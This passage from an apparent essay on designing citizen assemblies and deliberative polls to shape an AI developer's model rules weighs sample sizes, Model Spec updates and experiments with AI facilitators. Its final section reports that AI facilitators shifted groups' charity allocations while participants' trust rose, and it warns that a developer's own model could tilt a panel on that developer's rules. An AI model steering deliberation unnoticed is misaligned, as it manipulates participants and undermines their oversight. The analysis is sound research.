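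To test whether the experts influenced the result, organisers can give two panels one set of speakers and the other two a different set. This compares 50 people with 50, so only a difference of about 20 percentage points would be distinguishable from chance. Splitting the panel of 500 into halves with different speakers would be a better test, although each half would still have little time per rule.

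Davies lists five options for worldwide deliberation on AI, including a single global assembly and a series of "distributed dialogues". The dialogues resemble the four-panel design, but their panels would also differ in language and country. If panels in Brazil and Germany disagreed, the cause could be a real difference between the two publics or chance, and organisers would need at least two panels in each country to distinguish them.

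### Drafting first and testing afterwards

The developer could also divide its budget between two stages. An assembly of 50 people could meet for 40 hours and draft options for all 20 rules. A deliberative poll of 250 different people could then spend 8 hours on the five rules the assembly disagreed on most. The two stages would together use the full 4,000 hours.

The drafters would have 12 minutes each per rule, as in the other 40-hour designs, less the time they spend writing. Poll participants would have 9.6 minutes each per rule, four times as long as in the 500-person design, because they would consider only five rules. The poll's margin of error would be ±6.2 points. This design suits the hypothetical commission better than any of the three original designs, since a small group has time to find compromises and a larger one can test whether the public might accept them.

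The main weakness is that poll respondents can't choose an option that nobody drafted. If 5% of the public holds a view, there is an 8% chance that none of the 50 drafters holds it, and the drafters may also discard an idea that the public would have liked. The poll should therefore include the developer's existing rule, any option that a minority of the assembly asked to keep, and space for respondents to reject every option and explain why.

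The assembly's votes should determine which five rules go to the second stage. If the developer chose the rules, it could hold back any rule it expected to lose on.

If the poll's members reject one of the assembly's options, this may be because the drafters were unrepresentative or because the poll's members missed something that the drafters learned in 40 hours. Asking some of the drafters to explain their reasons to them, and a dissenting drafter to reply, would reduce the second problem.

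### Specifications that change while a panel meets

OpenAI published five updates to its Model Spec in less than 14 months. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the most recent, dated October 29, 2026. The gaps between updates ranged from about six weeks to eight months.

An assembly that takes a little over four months, including preparation, could easily miss several updates to the specification. If OpenAI had commissioned one on July 1, 2026, it would have published two updates before the assembly reported in early November. An assembly commissioned just after the December 2025 update would have finished before the next one. Organisers can't plan around updates unless the developer tells them its schedule.

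A rule can also become obsolete because the models have changed. In August 2026, OpenAI removed guidance from its Model Spec for models older than "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. Two months later, it reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the update also removed much of the detailed guidance on style. A panel that had spent the summer discussing that guidance would have wasted much of its time.

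The general approach seems to have outlasted the wording. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions and judged them "philosophically and practically similar". Other developers also give general reasons as well as rules. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) says its new document thoroughly explains the company's intentions and the reasons behind them.

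A panel could therefore agree on general principles that the developer applies to later models. For purchases, it might decide that an agent should ask before making any payment that would be hard to reverse. That principle could outlast several versions of the rule, but people could agree on it and still disagree about what it requires. Mowshowitz similarly says that many of the new Model Spec's examples have answers too obvious to show what a model should do in difficult cases.

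A panel can avoid this by testing each principle on hard cases before adopting it. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight for under $500 and then goes to sleep. The agent finds a non-refundable ticket for $300, and the price will rise to $600 within the hour. Someone who wants agents to avoid irreversible purchases may still want this one to buy the ticket. The panel's votes on ten such cases, with reasons, would guide the developer better than a principle alone.

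Another option is a standing panel whose members rotate. With 4,000 hours a year, a panel of 50 could meet for ten eight-hour days. A new question would usually wait no more than about five weeks for the next meeting, instead of four months for a new assembly. But the margin of error would be ±13.9 points, and members would have to stay available all year.

Rotation brings in new people, but they need training. If members needed four days of it, as in Toronto, training would take 40% of the meeting time in a one-year term or 20% in a two-year term. Longer terms save time, but members who spend two years listening to a developer's staff may come to think like them. Organisers could check for this by comparing the answers of new members with those of members about to leave.

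A single long assembly gives each question the most concentrated attention, so it is best for agreeing on principles. A standing panel is better for applying them as models change. If a developer needs to change a rule overnight for safety reasons, it could do so within the assembly's existing principles, and the panel could review the change at its next meeting.

### What AI facilitators change

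Professional facilitators can cost more than the participants. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) found in *Bringing Everyone to the Table* that American facilitators on one listing site typically charge $1,500 to $3,000 a day. With one facilitator for each table of five, each of the three original designs needs 100 days of facilitation, which would cost $150,000 to $300,000. Paying the participants $15 an hour would cost $60,000.

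If AI could do the facilitators' work at almost no cost, the savings would pay for another 10,000 to 20,000 participant-hours. This is the strongest argument for many parallel tables with AI facilitators. Organisers could also save money without AI by seating ten people at each table or using trained volunteers instead of professionals.

Alsobay and colleagues tested an AI facilitator in a randomised experiment with 281 groups of five decision-makers. Each group had ten minutes of text chat to choose the best of three cities to host a sporting event. The researchers divided the facts among the members so that each person's share favoured the wrong city. Some groups had no facilitator, some saw a written reminder to share information, some had a human facilitator, and some were facilitated by GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since removed from ChatGPT.

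| Facilitation | Groups in which everyone contributed a new fact | Groups that chose the best city |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 31% |
| Written reminder | 44% | 21% |
| Human | 47% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 23% |

GPT-4o made it more likely that every member contributed, perhaps because 68% of its messages addressed a particular member, compared with 25% of the human facilitators' messages. But the differences in how often groups chose the best city could easily be due to chance. The human facilitators were other participants rather than professionals, so the experiment doesn't show how GPT-4o compares with a skilled facilitator.

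A more recent experiment, reported in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), found that an AI facilitator improved group decisions. In it, 138 groups of three worked on a similar problem, in which they had to choose the best candidate for a job. The facilitator, based on GPT-5, summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members and argued for alternatives when a group seemed to agree too quickly. It was not told which candidate was best. The share of groups that chose correctly rose from 32.6% without the facilitator to 56.5% with it, whether it wrote to the whole group or privately to each member.

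Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and the facilitator made unanimous choices much more common. Part of the improvement may therefore reflect more agreement rather than better individual judgment. The two experiments used different models, group sizes and tasks, so it's unclear why only one found an effect on decisions. Neither tested a question about values, where a facilitator can't help the group find a correct answer.

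Researchers at Google DeepMind came closer to that situation. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 879 people in groups of three to divide real money between charities after five-minute text chats. Their second study, with 675 people, compared two kinds of AI facilitation with none. Neither significantly increased agreement, but most groups already largely agreed, which left little room for improvement.

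Participants still preferred having an AI facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. But messages were no more evenly divided among participants than without one. The facilitator that summarised the discussion wrote an average of 186 words per chat, while the three participants together wrote 128. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) calls this gap between participants' perceptions and researchers' measurements a recurring finding. Organisers therefore can't rely on satisfaction surveys to judge whether an AI facilitator has helped quiet members take part.

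### AI-written group statements

Other systems write a group's conclusions instead of guiding its discussion. The best-known is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested in Britain in 2024. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains how it works. Participants write down their opinions, and a language model drafts possible group statements. The system predicts how each participant would rank the drafts and simulates an election from those predictions. Participants can then criticise the winning statement, and the model revises it.

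*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those written by human mediators, and that the AI's statements incorporated dissenting views instead of only appealing to the majority. Participants had no direct contact with one another, as *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out, so the result shows that the system could write statements people liked, but not that it could replace a discussion.

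Such a system could save a large panel a lot of reading. If 500 people each wrote 100 words about one rule, each person would need about three and a half hours to read everyone else's contribution at 240 words a minute. A 200-word group statement would take less than a minute. But *Habermolt* (2026) notes that AI makes the mediator faster without reducing the participants' work, since they still have to read, write and return as the discussion develops. The panel could cover more in its 4,000 hours, but people would still need time to think about what they had read.

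Selecting statements for broad support also has a drawback. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites an argument by Volpe that optimising for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation. Nearly everyone might endorse a statement that agents should ask about purchases "when appropriate", but the developer would not learn from it when asking is appropriate. In a two-stage design, organisers could have the AI draft two or three conflicting options for members to edit, and keep all of them on the ballot.

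### Members' own ability to deliberate

Saving time can also reduce what members gain from an assembly. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues argue in *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (DemocracyNext, July 2026) that assemblies exist partly to build people's ability to reason, listen and reach decisions together. They expect 50 people who meet over many weekends to develop these abilities more fully than 1,000 people in one short online session. On this view, the 500-person design is worse than it appears from its margin of error alone.

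Chwalisz and colleagues distinguish between tools that support these abilities and tools that replace them. They have little objection to transcription and translation. In Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, 40 assembly members deliberated in seven languages and received daily summaries in their own language, which facilitators had reviewed. They are much more critical of AI that sorts a group's ideas into themes, because members learn by doing this themselves. They are also much more critical of AI moderators that give everyone exactly equal time, because someone telling a painful story may need longer than someone who agrees with the last speaker.

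This last objection counts against the equal turns assumed in the 4,000-hour calculation. Equal time is a useful check on whether people had a chance to speak, but strictly enforcing it could make a discussion worse. A facilitator could instead privately encourage people who have said little to speak, as some online platforms already do.

The wider argument about ability is plausible but largely untested. Chwalisz and colleagues call for ways to measure whether different designs strengthen these skills. They also have their own interests, since DemocracyNext promotes assemblies and one of them co-founded Dembrane, whose software Esch-sur-Alzette used.

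A developer that plans a standing panel has a practical reason to care whether members become better citizens, even if it only wants advice on 20 rules, because members who learn to run their own discussions will need less help at later meetings. The case for cheaper parallel tables is stronger for a one-day poll that tests finished options.

### A developer's model as moderator

A developer could save money by having its own model moderate a panel on its own rules. This creates a conflict of interest, because the model might favour the existing rule or soften criticism of the company. It could also influence the result without anyone intending it.

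In the charity experiment, one charity received 5.5 percentage points less of the budget from groups with an AI facilitator than from groups without one. Parisi and colleagues suggest that the facilitators gave unusual proposals extra weight by repeating them in summaries. The analysis was exploratory, and the facilitators' developer had no obvious stake in which charity won. But participants reported greater trust in the process in the same conditions where the AI influenced the outcome, so organisers can't rely on members to notice a problem.

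A shift of that size would exceed the 500-person panel's 4.4-point margin of error, although a share of a charity budget is not the same as a share of votes. A bigger panel would not protect against such a shift, because adding members reduces sampling error but leaves the moderator's influence unchanged if the same model moderates every table.

Organisers could randomly assign human facilitators to half the tables and compare the results, but they would need about 1,300 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5.5-point difference on a single rule. With only 500 people in total, keeping the developer's model out of the discussion would be safer. An independent organiser could use human facilitators, or choose another company's model and publish its instructions and the transcripts, with members' names removed. If the budget covers only AI facilitation, limiting the AI to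 timekeeping, translation and private reminders would avoid the summaries that seem to have shifted the charity groups' decisions.
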